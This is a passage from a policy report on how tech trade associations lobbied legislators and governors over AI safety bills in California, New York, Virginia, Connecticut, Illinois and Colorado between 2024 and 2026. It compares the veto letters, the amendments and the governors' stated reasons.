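By August the bill was in the Assembly, and some opponents had started writing to Governor Gavin Newsom before the final votes. On August 22 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), asked him to veto the bill if it passed. The next day, CalChamber's *Floor Alert* gave legislators a short list of reasons to vote no and compared the bill to a law requiring engine designers to guarantee that nobody would ever build a dangerous car with their engine.

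On August 28, 2024, Chamber of Progress announced in *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* a veto request from eight organizations that described themselves as coming from across the ideological spectrum. The other seven were NetChoice, R Street, TechFreedom, the Bay Area Council, the Context Fund, the startup group Engine and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. The Assembly passed the bill 49 to 15 that day, according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, and the Senate then gave final approval 29 to 9.

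CalChamber (2024) sent its own veto request on September 6 with 13 other organizations, including the National Venture Capital Association and several local chambers of commerce. The letter opened with Newsom's warning, at a Berkeley event that year, about the danger of chasing "a shiny object". As an alternative, the signatories offered to support an executive order on AI safety or a different bill the following year.

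### What the amendments changed

Wiener amended the bill several times, most heavily on August 15. Nathan Calvin was a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the outside groups that sponsored the bill. His *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* listed the changes and attributed them to talks with industry, academics and open-source developers. The table compares the March version with the bill that passed.

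| March 2024 version | Opponents' objection | Bill as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Covers models that perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations | Developers cannot tell which models qualify | No performance test; a model must exceed 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost |
| Positive safety determination | Impossible to make before training | No such determination; developers assess the risk before release |
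| Certification under penalty of perjury | Criminal liability for an uncertain judgment | No perjury penalty |
| Frontier Model Division | Its rules could conflict with federal ones | No division; an existing agency takes over its main duties, under a nine-member board |
| Ability to shut down every copy | Impossible for open models | Covers only copies under the developer's control |
| Penalties of 10% and 30% of cost; deletion of models | Far too harsh | Same percentages, but only after harm or an imminent threat; no explicit mention of deletion |
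| Identity checks on cloud customers | Intrusive | Still in the bill |

Opponents therefore won at least part of what they asked for on most of these points, but the letters were not the only pressure. Anthropic was heavily involved in the amendments, as Fortune (2024) reported, and it was negotiating for itself.

No trade association softened its position. CalChamber's coalition acknowledged in the floor alert that amendments had "touched on" perjury and the timing of training. In September it said the amendments had affected only the edges of the bill, and that no amendment could repair something "broken at its core". If the coalition had believed this all along, its long lists of drafting problems were not the reason for its opposition, and Wiener could not have won its neutrality by fixing them. Anthropic did soften its position, telling Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably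 outweighed its harms, according to Fortune (2024), but it did not endorse the bill.

Some late criticism also no longer matched the bill's text. The engine comparison was based on the assumption that developers would have to guarantee safety and would be "automatically liable" for any harm. By then the bill required "reasonable care", the usual standard in injury lawsuits, and covered only harm that the developer's model had caused or materially enabled. CalChamber also complained that the definition of critical harm included automated phishing campaigns, but it included only those that caused damage on the scale of $500 million.

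### Regulating misuse instead of development

The opponents' most consistent argument was that the state should punish people who misuse AI rather than regulate how companies build it. NetChoice (2024) and its seven co-signers called SB 1047's regulation of development its "fundamental problem". In an August 30 letter urging a veto, SIIA and the Consumer Technology Association (CTA) (2024) added that no standards yet existed for measuring the risk of misuse, so developers could not know whether they had done enough.

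This argument is strongest for open models. Anyone can download such a model, retrain it and run it privately, and the developer cannot see what they do. A developer that might have to pay for the consequences has good reason to keep its best models closed. Startups and academics who rely on open models would then lose access, even though the bill placed no duties on them.

The sponsors replied that the leading developers had already promised to do most of what the bill required. In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, told the White House that they would test their models for biological and cybersecurity risks before release. In *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, published by his office, Senator Scott Wiener described SB 1047 as writing those promises into law. CalChamber's coalition cited the same promises as evidence that its members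 took safety seriously, which makes it hard to argue that the tests were infeasible. Still, a company can reasonably agree to run a test voluntarily but object to being sued over how well it ran it.

Punishing misuse is also a weak remedy for the harms that SB 1047 covered. Someone who kills thousands of people with a pathogen cannot compensate the victims and may not be afraid of prison. If a model does serious damage while acting on its own, there may be no malicious user to punish. In these cases, prevention has to involve the developer or the cloud company, because nobody else can act beforehand.

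CTA's opposition to bills that do regulate uses further weakens the argument. In August 2025 CTA asked Newsom to veto five AI bills, including AB 1018, on AI in high-risk decisions, and SB 503, on AI in health care (CTA, 2025). CTA had specific complaints about each bill, mainly broad definitions and mandatory outside audits, so the letter does not prove bad faith. But a legislator who switched from regulating models to regulating uses could not count on CTA's support.

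### Whether the harms were theoretical

Chamber of Progress wrote in March 2024 that SB 1047 forced developers to write "speculative fiction" about scenarios with "no basis in reality". In their August letter, the eight organizations called the harms "entirely theoretical" and noted that nobody had used an AI model to cause mass casualties. They also cited research concluding that language models cannot learn new skills independently. Even if that research was right, it did not address the bill's main concern, since a person can misuse the skills a model already has.

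Opponents disagreed about the danger. In the May letter, CalChamber's coalition warned of "the very real risks posed by small but malicious models". The Silicon Valley Leadership Group signed both that letter and the one that called the harms theoretical.

The judiciary committee's staff replied that Chamber of Progress was contradicting the industry's own leaders, many of whom had signed a 2023 statement that AI posed a risk of human extinction. The staff also quoted Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, who both supported the bill. This showed that serious people were worried, but expert concern is not evidence of harm, and there was fairly little such evidence in 2024.

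There is now considerably more evidence of risk from AI models. In 2025 Senator Scott Wiener's office cited "concerning capability jumps" in the developers' own reports. That November, Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to do most of the work in attacks on about 30 organizations, a few of which succeeded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired, found that several developers had added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

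The August letter's narrow claim apparently still holds, because nobody has publicly traced a mass-casualty attack to an AI model. "Could not rule out" also falls far short of a demonstrated attack. But "no basis in reality" is no longer defensible. AI-run cyberattacks have happened, though the reported ones fell well short of the bill's $500 million threshold, and developers themselves consider the biological risk serious enough to spend money on.

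### Whether the bill favored incumbents

Chamber of Progress argued that SB 1047 would entrench the largest AI companies. The bill treated a "derivative" model, built on an existing one, more leniently than a new model, which would give companies a reason to build on a large developer's model instead of training their own. The group's *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* added that new developers would have to pay for compliance before they knew whether their model would succeed.

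Wiener replied that the duties applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the vast majority of startups would have no new duties. The original bill also required large developers and cloud companies to publish uniform prices, a provision meant to help small companies. Wiener removed it in August after startups as well as larger companies complained, according to Calvin.

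The reply answers most of the objection. A rule like this may give some advantage to established companies, which already have lawyers and safety teams, but a rival that can spend $100 million on one training run can probably afford a safety protocol too. If Chamber of Progress's argument were right, its own corporate partners, such as Google, would have been among the main beneficiaries, so it is odd that the incumbents' associations fought the bill so hard. These companies could still have opposed a law that hurt their rivals more than themselves, but the associations' opposition suggests that they did not expect to gain much from it. The threat to startups that use open models is more plausible, though it depends on how developers such as Meta would have responded.

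### The veto message and the letters

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. Newsom (2024) accepted some of the opponents' arguments and explicitly rejected others.

| Argument in the letters | Newsom's position |
|---|---|
| A model's size is a poor guide to its risk | Agreed; smaller, specialized models may be just as dangerous |
| The law should focus on risky uses | Largely agreed; the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting |
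| The bill would harm innovation | Agreed, but in milder terms |
| California should leave the issue to the federal government | Disagreed; a California-only approach "may well be warranted" |
| Safety standards do not exist yet | Partly agreed; rules need a basis in evidence, but the state cannot wait for a catastrophe |
| The harms are theoretical | Disagreed with those who say "there's no problem here to solve" |
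| The bill threatens open models, imposes unworkable shutdown duties and favors incumbents | Not addressed |

The overlap does not show that the letters persuaded Newsom. He had warned against overregulation months earlier, and CalChamber quoted that warning back to him, so his views also influenced its argument. Prominent California Democrats had also objected, including Nancy Pelosi and Representative Zoe Lofgren, whose letter CalChamber (2024) had publicized. Newsom could therefore veto the bill without appearing to side only with industry.

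Newsom's main argument, that small models can be as dangerous as large ones, was awkward for the opponents because the obvious remedy is a law that covers more developers, which the associations did not want. The opponents did get roughly the alternative that CalChamber had proposed, a new attempt the following year. Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend how California should regulate frontier models.

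### SB 942: the same groups accept a bill

On August 24, 2024, one day after the floor alert against SB 1047, TechNet, CalChamber, CCIA and NetChoice withdrew their opposition to another AI bill, SB 942. That bill required companies to give the public free tools for detecting AI-generated content, as KQED reported. TechNet (2024) wrote to the bill's author, Senator Josh Becker, that the four groups were now neutral because amendments and a later start date had eased their doubts that the requirements were technically feasible. They still expected compliance to take significant investment. Newsom signed the bill that September.

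SB 942 was a much smaller threat to the companies than SB 1047. It required them to add a feature to their products, while SB 1047 could have stopped them from releasing a model and exposed them to penalties of tens of millions of dollars. A delay and some technical changes could therefore settle the dispute over SB 942 but not the one over SB 1047. The SB 942 negotiations show that these groups could reach a compromise when they wanted one.

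### SB 53 and the objections to it

The experts' report, published in June 2025, recommended more transparency from developers, reporting of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener then rewrote SB 53 to put much of this into law. The Senate had already passed the bill 37 to 0, so that vote is weak evidence of support for the safety duties, most of which Wiener added later.

In its August 12 letter, CTA reminded Newsom that he had said "we must get this right" about SB 1047, and argued that SB 53 still did not get it right. CTA objected mainly to a new requirement for outside audits. It also warned that signing any of the five bills would probably lower California's place in CTA's own ranking of innovation-friendly states.

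The Business Software Alliance (2025), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, wrote to the Assembly Appropriations Committee nine days later. It argued that auditors of AI models, unlike accountants, had no agreed standards, and that published safety protocols could give criminals a "roadmap". As an example of a drafting problem, it said a developer would have to report a critical safety incident if a clerical error briefly gave an employee access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), even if the employee had changed nothing.

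Wiener changed the bill substantially on September 5. An analysis for the California State Assembly says the changes narrowed it "to address opposition concerns". They removed the audits, which would have begun in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Unauthorized access to a model's weights now counted as an incident only if it led to death or injury, so the clerical-error example no longer applied. The full duties now applied only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, up from $100 million. Smaller frontier developers kept some lighter duties, such as reporting serious incidents.

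CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet welcomed the amendments to SB 53 but still opposed the bill unless it changed further, a softer position than their flat opposition to SB 1047. They wanted 60 days to correct violations and objected to a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error", although $1 million was the maximum and the amount depended on how serious the violation was. BSA, CTA, Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group remained on the Assembly's list of opponents, though the staff cautioned that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest changes.

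The three groups' leading objection was that SB 53 regulated small developers too lightly. A year earlier, CalChamber's coalition had warned that SB 1047 would devastate startups. The two complaints are compatible in principle, because the coalition had always said that size was a poor measure of risk. The governor's experts had also cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size. But the groups' example, the Chinese company DeepSeek, does not support their proposed remedy. By standard estimates, training its V3 model took roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, about a thirtieth of SB 53's threshold, so removing the revenue test would not have brought DeepSeek under the law. The example is better evidence against the computing threshold, which SB 1047 also used.

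### Why SB 53 became law

The Assembly passed SB 53 by 45 votes to 7 (California Senate Rules Committee, 2025). Newsom signed it on September 29, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. He wrote in *SB 53 Signing Message* (Newsom, 2025) that the law would help the state monitor and respond to serious incidents.

The most important reason was probably that SB 53 required much less of developers. It has large developers follow safety rules they write themselves, whereas SB 1047 would have banned the release of unreasonably risky models. For a model that cost $100 million in computing power to train, the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million.

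The bill also came out of a process Newsom had started, which made it harder for him to reject. Its supporters used this as deliberately as CalChamber had used his Berkeley speech. In a September 24 letter that Encode (2025) published, groups that had campaigned against the harms of social media stressed that the bill followed his own experts' recommendations. Anthropic, which supported the bill, also helped by telling legislators that it and other leading developers already did most of what the bill required, so opponents could not credibly call the duties unworkable.

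Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 explain less about why he signed SB 53. SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and, like SB 1047, applied regardless of how anyone used a model. If his objection to regulating only the largest models had been decisive, he should have vetoed SB 53 too.

Newsom vetoed some of the other bills on the associations' lists. He signed AB 853, which extended SB 942's approach to online platforms and camera makers, but vetoed SB 7, a bill on automated decisions at work that CTA had opposed. AB 1064 would have restricted companion chatbots for children. On September 19, a coalition led by CCIA (2025) asked Newsom to veto it, citing vague definitions and unreasonable standards for what companies should know about their users. CCIA (2025) repeated the request after he signed SB 53. Newsom vetoed the bill on October 13 because he thought it might amount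 to a ban on minors' use of chatbots, and the same day he signed SB 243, a narrower law on companion chatbots. In Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025), AB 1064's sponsor blamed the veto on a "multimillion-dollar pressure campaign".

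## Pressure on governors: Virginia, New York, Connecticut and Illinois

Between February 2025 and June 2026, many of the groups that kept fighting after a bill passed in California also asked the governors of Virginia, New York, Connecticut and Illinois to veto AI bills. Only Virginia's governor did. New York's governor signed after negotiating a much weaker text, and the other two signed bills they already supported.

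A governor is an attractive target for a group that has lost in the legislature, because the group has to persuade one person instead of a majority in either chamber. Vetoes also usually stand, since legislators need a two-thirds vote to override one in Virginia, New York and Connecticut, and three-fifths in Illinois. The governor has to decide by a deadline, so opponents know when to apply pressure. Governors can also bargain, since a sponsor who has worked on a bill for a year may accept large changes rather than lose it.

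| Bill | Groups that asked for a veto | Main objections | Governor's decision | Governor's stated view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia HB 2094 | R Street, U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Chamber of Progress | Existing laws are enough; small firms would suffer | Glenn Youngkin vetoed it on March 24, 2025 | It would harm jobs, investment and startups |
| New York RAISE Act | NetChoice, CCIA | Developers would answer for other people's misuse; vague duties | Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, on condition of a rewrite | It lacked "adequate specificity" |
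| Connecticut SB 5 | NetChoice, CCIA | Patchwork, free speech, overlap with existing laws | Ned Lamont signed it in May 2026 | It strikes "a good balance" |
| Illinois SB 315 | CCIA | No standards exist for auditing AI developers | JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026 | Congress should have acted but had not |

### Virginia: the veto of HB 2094

R Street began opposing Virginia's high-risk AI bill while it was still in committee. In *R Street Testimony in Opposition to VA HB 2094*, Thierer (2025) told a House subcommittee on January 27 that the bill copied European regulation and treated innovators as "guilty until proven innocent". He cited a state estimate that enforcement would require three new officials at $425,475 a year, and predicted the real number would be far higher. He warned of a "highly politicized permitting process", although the bill required companies to assess and manage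 risks, not to obtain permits. He recommended applying existing civil rights and consumer laws instead, and updating them where they fell short.

The bill passed along party lines, with Democrats in favor, and the groups turned to Youngkin, a Republican. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *House Bill 2094* (2025), a letter dated February 19, Jordan Crenshaw objected that nobody had checked how the bill fitted with the Virginia Human Rights Act. He added that the bill, unlike the state's privacy law, had no explicit relief for small businesses. The next day, R Street Institute (2025) made a more political appeal, telling Youngkin that the bill went against President Trump's January order on AI and a speech Vice President JD Vance had just given in Paris.

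In a March 19, 2025, op-ed for Cardinal News, *Virginia leads the country in tech talent*, Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress warned that the bill could turn Virginia "from an AI hub into a ghost town" and cited his group's estimate of $290 million in compliance costs. He argued that large companies such as Google, one of his group's founding partners, could absorb the expense but startups could not.

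Youngkin vetoed the bill hours before his midnight deadline, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Virginia Governor Vetoes High-Risk AI Bill*. In his *Governor's Veto* (2025), he argued, as the groups had, that existing laws covered discrimination and privacy, that small firms without large legal departments would bear the heaviest burden, and that the state would lose jobs and investment. He also cited his executive order on AI and his goal of helping to launch 10,000 startups. He did not mention Europe, the patchwork of state laws, the risk of lawsuits or the $290 million.

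Youngkin's warning against "stifling the AI industry as it is taking off" is especially close to a line in R Street's letter, which quoted Vance's warning about killing an industry "just as it's taking off". Youngkin may well have taken the phrase directly from Vance's speech. The rest of the overlap consists of arguments that a pro-business Republican would probably have made anyway.

The argument that existing law is enough is only partly convincing. As the groups said, discrimination in hiring or housing is illegal whether a person or a program is responsible. But a rejected applicant may never learn that software played a part, and so may have no reason to sue. Impact assessments would have made companies look for bias before anyone complained.

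Some consumer advocates were glad to see the bill fail, for the opposite reason. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025) said loopholes would have made the bill almost meaningless in practice. Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports also told legislators to aim higher, according to Pluribus News' *Youngkin AI veto signals growing anti-regulation push* (2025). The sponsor, Delegate Michelle Maldonado, had tried to satisfy both business and consumer groups but drew critics from both. She had offered to keep negotiating before the law would have taken effect in 2026. Virginia's governor can return a bill with proposed amendments, so Youngkin could have tried to fix HB 2094 if its details had been his main objection.

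### New York: the RAISE Act in the legislature

On May 12, 2025, nine opponents of the RAISE Act sent legislative leaders a joint letter, R Street Institute's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025). The signatories were R Street, NetChoice, Chamber of Progress, CCIA, SIIA, BSA, TechFreedom, the startup group Engine and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute. Chilson signed in his own name, and a note said his signature did not imply the institute's endorsement.

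The signatories objected to yearly independent audits, fines tied to a developer's spending on computing and staff, and liability for what other people did with a model. They also asked why the bill exempted Empire AI, a state-backed research project, if powerful models were so dangerous.

The bill changed before the legislature passed it on June 12. The introduced version, New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act*, referred to audit reports and had a section protecting employees. The version that passed, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), dropped both, set fixed maximum penalties and no longer exempted Empire AI by name. So the signatories had won two of their main points, on audits and on how to calculate fines, before the bill reached Hochul. No public document shows whether their letter led to these changes.

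The legislature removed the audit provision before the deal with Hochul, so lobbying of the governor cannot explain its removal. Later accounts often get this wrong. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), for example, lists the audit among the provisions that the deal removed.

On June 17, NetChoice and CCIA both asked Governor Hochul to veto New York's S6953B. In *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, Hedger (2025) argued for NetChoice that the bill was vague, misplaced liability, would add to a patchwork of state laws and reduce innovation, and would violate the First Amendment by compelling speech. He compared the bill to holding a carmaker liable when a driver speeds.

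The comparison doesn't match the bill's terms very well. Hedger complained that developers would answer for "unforeseen, creative misuses", but the bill attributed harm by another person to the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the misuse was reasonably foreseeable, and better design or security could have prevented or reduced it. Private individuals could not sue under the bill. Hedger's objection about uncertainty was stronger, because a developer would have had to judge whether a model posed an "unreasonable risk" before releasing it, and the attorney general could later seek up to $10 million for a first violation.

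CCIA (2025) also claimed that the bill would eliminate legal protections developers use to manage the risk of misuse. The passed text contains no such provision and expressly lets a developer argue that someone else was responsible. CCIA may have been working from an earlier draft.

### Six months of lobbying and a chapter amendment

Hochul had until the end of the year to decide on the RAISE Act. New York's governor normally has ten days to act on a bill during the legislative session and 30 days outside it, but that period begins only when the legislature delivers the bill (Andrews, *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*). The legislature did not deliver this one until December (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*), which gave both sides six months to lobby her.

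By November, NetChoice and the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and smaller AI companies, were pressing Governor Hochul to reject the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). Opponents also ran advertisements. eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* reported that industry groups that had held fundraisers for Hochul pushed hard for changes.

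Hochul used a New York procedure called a chapter amendment, in which the governor and legislative leaders agree on changes to a bill that has already passed. The governor signs the original bill, and the legislature passes a second one early the next year to make the changes. Legislators have a strong reason to agree, because the governor can otherwise veto the original. The procedure is meant partly for small corrections, but it can also replace almost all of a law.

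Hochul's opening offer on the RAISE Act copied California's SB 53 almost word for word. Legislators at first refused, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). The final deal kept California's text as its base, but the sponsors won back some of their provisions. Developers would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, instead of California's 15 days, and the duty to report would begin once they reasonably believed an incident had occurred. They would also have to describe "in detail" how they handle risks, and a new state office would oversee them.

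Hochul signed the original bill on December 19, about a week after Trump's executive order against state AI laws. In her approval memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she wrote that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and they take effect in January 2027. The amending bill, New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced the whole article that the original had created.

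| Issue | As passed in June 2025 | As amended in 2026 | Did the groups ask for this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing dangerous models | Banned if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable | No ban | Largely; NetChoice called "unreasonable risk" too vague |
| Maximum penalties | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million | In part; they objected to heavy liability, not to these sums |
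| Who has the full duties | Developers that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | No; CCIA had criticized a revenue test in California |
| Unauthorized access to a model's weights | Reportable if it showed an increased risk of critical harm | Reportable only if it causes death or injury | Not in New York; BSA had raised the issue in California |
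| Reporting deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if people are in imminent danger | No |
| New models | No separate report on each model | A public report with each new model | No |
| Oversight | Attorney general and homeland security division | New office with power to write rules; large developers pay its costs | No |

The first two changes matter most. The original bill could have stopped a company from releasing a model, but the final law mainly requires companies to publish and follow their own plans. If the state finds that a plan is poor, it cannot use this law to block the model for that reason.

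The other changes suggest that the industry did not simply dictate the text. The groups had not asked for a regulator with power to add reporting requirements, and California's law has no equivalent. The RAISE Act's sponsors had not wanted the revenue test, and CCIA may not have wanted it either, since it had criticized the same test in SB 53. The amended law again exempts Empire AI, despite the May letter.

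OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support after the signing. Tech:NYC (2025), which represents New York's technology companies, welcomed the law's alignment with California's as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy". Assembly Member Alex Bores, one of the sponsors, told City & State New York that the deal had proved SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety".

The deal also shows that a governor can respond to the patchwork argument by copying another state's law instead of vetoing a bill. Whether that helps the industry depends on which law the governor copies. Hochul chose California's, which Senator Wiener had already narrowed to meet opponents' concerns, so New York adopted its lower penalties and revenue test almost unchanged. The associations' work in Sacramento may therefore have influenced New York's law more than their letters to Hochul did.

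### Connecticut: two veto threats and a signature

In Connecticut, AI bills by state Senator James Maroney passed the Senate in 2024 and 2025 but collapsed before reaching Governor Lamont, who had threatened a veto, according to International Business Times UK's *Connecticut Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Banning AI Sex Chatbots for Minors*. Lamont, a Democrat, worried that broad regulation would drive businesses out of the state. The House did not vote on the 2025 bill.

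Maroney and Lamont reached a deal in 2026. The new bill, SB 5, incorporated proposals the governor had requested and, as the Future of Privacy Forum noted, dropped the earlier plan for a single framework covering high-risk AI.

The associations opposed the bill anyway. CCIA submitted critical comments for a hearing on March 4. On May 7, six days after the House passed the bill, CCIA asked Lamont to veto it. Its policy manager, Kyle Sepe, warned of "a fragmented regulatory environment", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

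NetChoice (2026) had written the day before, reminding Lamont that his administration had worried about a patchwork in 2025 and suggesting that he keep the bill's training and research programs but drop its regulations. Much of its constitutional argument concerned social media rather than AI, including a health warning that would fill 75% of a young user's screen for 30 seconds. On AI, it argued that "catastrophic risk" was too vague and that existing laws covered most harms.

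As evidence for the last point, NetChoice cited a memorandum from Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, on how current law applies to AI. But Tong had helped write SB 5, so he evidently saw no conflict between enforcing old laws and adding new ones, which makes his memorandum weak support for a veto.

Lamont's office had helped write the bill. He signed it on May 27, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill 5 and the New Compliance Frontier for AI in Connecticut* (2026), and announced the signing on June 2. In his office's *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (2026), he praised the bill's balance between protection and innovation and said the state could "no longer wait for Washington".

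The letters failed, but the industry had already avoided the law it feared more. Lamont's earlier threats had led legislators to remove the broad duties to assess and manage risk. The associations shared his concern about business, but his threats alone do not show that they had persuaded him.

### Illinois: a fight over audits

SB 315 divided the industry more openly than the other bills. OpenAI and Anthropic testified in support. TechNet, NetChoice, CCIA, Chamber of Progress and the American Innovators Network opposed it, mainly because of its yearly outside audit requirement.

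Amy Bos of NetChoice made the most detailed case in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), testimony given to a House committee on May 26. Bos said that the bill required "generally accepted auditing standards" when none existed for frontier AI, and that companies would have to hire "non-existent auditors" or risk penalties of up to $3 million. NetChoice asked legislators to remove the audit, or at least first study whether anyone could carry it out.

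*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, called this argument weak for two reasons. The audits do not begin until 2028, which gives auditors time to prepare, and they check only whether a developer follows its own published safety plan, which does not require agreement on how safe a model should be. The center conceded, however, that an auditor can do little with a vague plan, and that several developers' plans are vague. The opponents were right that standards are immature, but a legal requirement may be the quickest way to get companies to pay for better ones.

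The American Innovators Network's objection was less persuasive. Its director, Jeremy Kudon, said startups with few or no lawyers would struggle to pay for audits, according to *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026). The bill's full duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Kudon replied that this would soon be "actually not that much money" in AI, but a company of that size can afford both lawyers and an auditor. He argued more persuasively that the audit requirement departed from the common framework California and New York had just adopted.

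Critics got some changes. After the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, joked that his next-door neighbor could qualify as an auditor, the sponsor added rules on who could do the work and how to protect confidential information. Other amendments delayed the main duties from 2027 to 2028. Schweikert attributes the amendments to requests from a state agency, the Secure AI Project, Anthropic and Senate Republicans. TechNet still objected after the amendments.

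The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5, and the House passed it unanimously on May 27. *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate* (Varona, 2026) reported that Pritzker announced the same day that he would sign it. CCIA (2026) still asked him to veto it on June 5. It urged Illinois to study auditing first and recommended the approach that Virginia and Connecticut had just enacted. For Connecticut, it cited SB 5, which it had asked Lamont to veto four weeks earlier. CCIA could support one part of a long law and oppose the rest without contradicting itself, but it did not tell Pritzker that it had opposed the law.

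Pritzker signed the Illinois bill on July 6. Capitol News Illinois reported that he blamed the lack of a federal law on politicians who were "captive to special interests". The law also gives the industry something it wants by barring Illinois cities and counties from making their own AI rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine noted.

### Influence when governors have their own reasons

The groups made similar arguments in all four states but got very different results, so the arguments alone cannot explain what the governors did. Each governor's political situation explains more. Youngkin, a Republican, faced a Democratic bill that conflicted with his party's national policy. Lamont had negotiated the Connecticut bill, and Pritzker had promised to sign the Illinois bill, which passed with a veto-proof majority. Even an excellent letter would probably have failed in Connecticut or Illinois, and Youngkin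 might have vetoed HB 2094 without receiving any letters.

When a governor and a group use the same language, that is weak evidence that the group influenced the governor, because lobbyists choose arguments they expect a governor to like. R Street quoted Vance to Youngkin, and NetChoice quoted Lamont's own concerns to him. It would be stronger evidence if a governor had done something unexpected that a group had specifically requested, but that didn't clearly happen in any of the four cases.

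New York comes closest to a clear case of lobbying changing a governor's position. Hochul belonged to the same party as the bill's sponsors, yet she insisted on removing its strictest provision and cutting its penalties by 90%. The months of lobbying probably made her more willing to weaken the bill. But she may also have chosen California's text simply because another large Democratic state had just enacted it and the leading developers could accept it. Early drafts of the deal and records of her staff's meetings with lobbyists would help distinguish between these explanations.

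The developers' positions may also have mattered more than the trade associations' letters. When OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, legislators could vote for audits without appearing to threaten the companies that would be audited. NetChoice and CCIA could still say the audits were unworkable, but two of the companies most directly affected had told the legislature they were willing to try them.

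## Delay, repeal and lawsuits after a law has passed

A bill often takes effect a year or more after it is signed. In the meantime, its opponents can ask legislators to delay or rewrite it, or ask a court to block it. Opponents of Colorado's SB 24-205, the first broad state law on high-risk AI, tried all three. Governor Jared Polis signed the law in May 2024 and its replacement two years later, before the original had taken effect.

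### A signature "with reservations"

The Colorado legislature passed Senator Robert Rodriguez's bill, SB24-205, four weeks after it was introduced. Business groups disagreed about whether to oppose it or seek amendments. FastDemocracy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence*, a record of lobbyists' declared positions, lists the Consumer Technology Association, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce as opponents. Google, Microsoft and Salesforce wanted amendments, as did many banks, insurers and hospitals. At a House hearing on May 4, TechNet, the Colorado Technology Association and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce also asked for changes, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB24-205* (2024). Witnesses for three labor organizations testified against the bill, apparently because they thought it was too weak. Only one witness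 supported it as written.

The U.S. Chamber asked for a veto of Colorado's bill on May 7, a day before its final passage. Chamber of Progress (2024) made its own request three days later, warning that the bill would force companies to reveal "essential business intelligence" to competitors. That warning was exaggerated, because the bill let companies withhold trade secrets. The group wanted Colorado to strengthen its civil rights laws instead of enacting the bill, so that the same rules would apply whether or not software was involved.

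Polis signed the bill on May 17. He wrote that he had reservations about the "complex compliance regime" and feared that state-by-state rules would hamper innovation, according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. His administration had wanted a task force instead of a law. The attorney general's office, by contrast, had testified that it worried the bill had too few guardrails.

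Rodriguez had tried to avoid a patchwork of state laws by working with Connecticut's James Maroney on matching bills that other states could copy, but Governor Lamont's veto threat stopped Maroney's. On May 24, a week after Polis signed Rodriguez's bill, 16 organizations including TechNet, CCIA and Chamber of Progress complained in a letter, AFSA's *SB24-205, Industry Concerns* (2024), that Colorado was now at "a unique disadvantage". They asked for a place in a task force and for substantial amendments, and cautioned that a late start date would not be enough. CCIA's lobbyist registered as an opponent of the signed bill that same day.

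The groups soon got a promise that the law would be revised before it took effect. Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and Rodriguez, the bill's sponsor, made it in a joint letter, State of Colorado (2024), published on June 13, within a month of the signing. They planned to narrow the definition of AI, focus on developers instead of small companies that use other firms' software, and replace advance disclosure with investigations after the fact. All of these changes would reduce the burden on business.

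### Two failed rewrites and a delay

The legislature set up a task force, and both sides brought it lists of changes. On December 20, 2024, Champoux (2024), in *Proposals to Improve SB24-205*, presented the requests of the Colorado Technology Association, TechNet and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce. They wanted:

- narrower definitions of "high-risk" systems and "consequential decisions"
- time to correct violations before the state could penalize them
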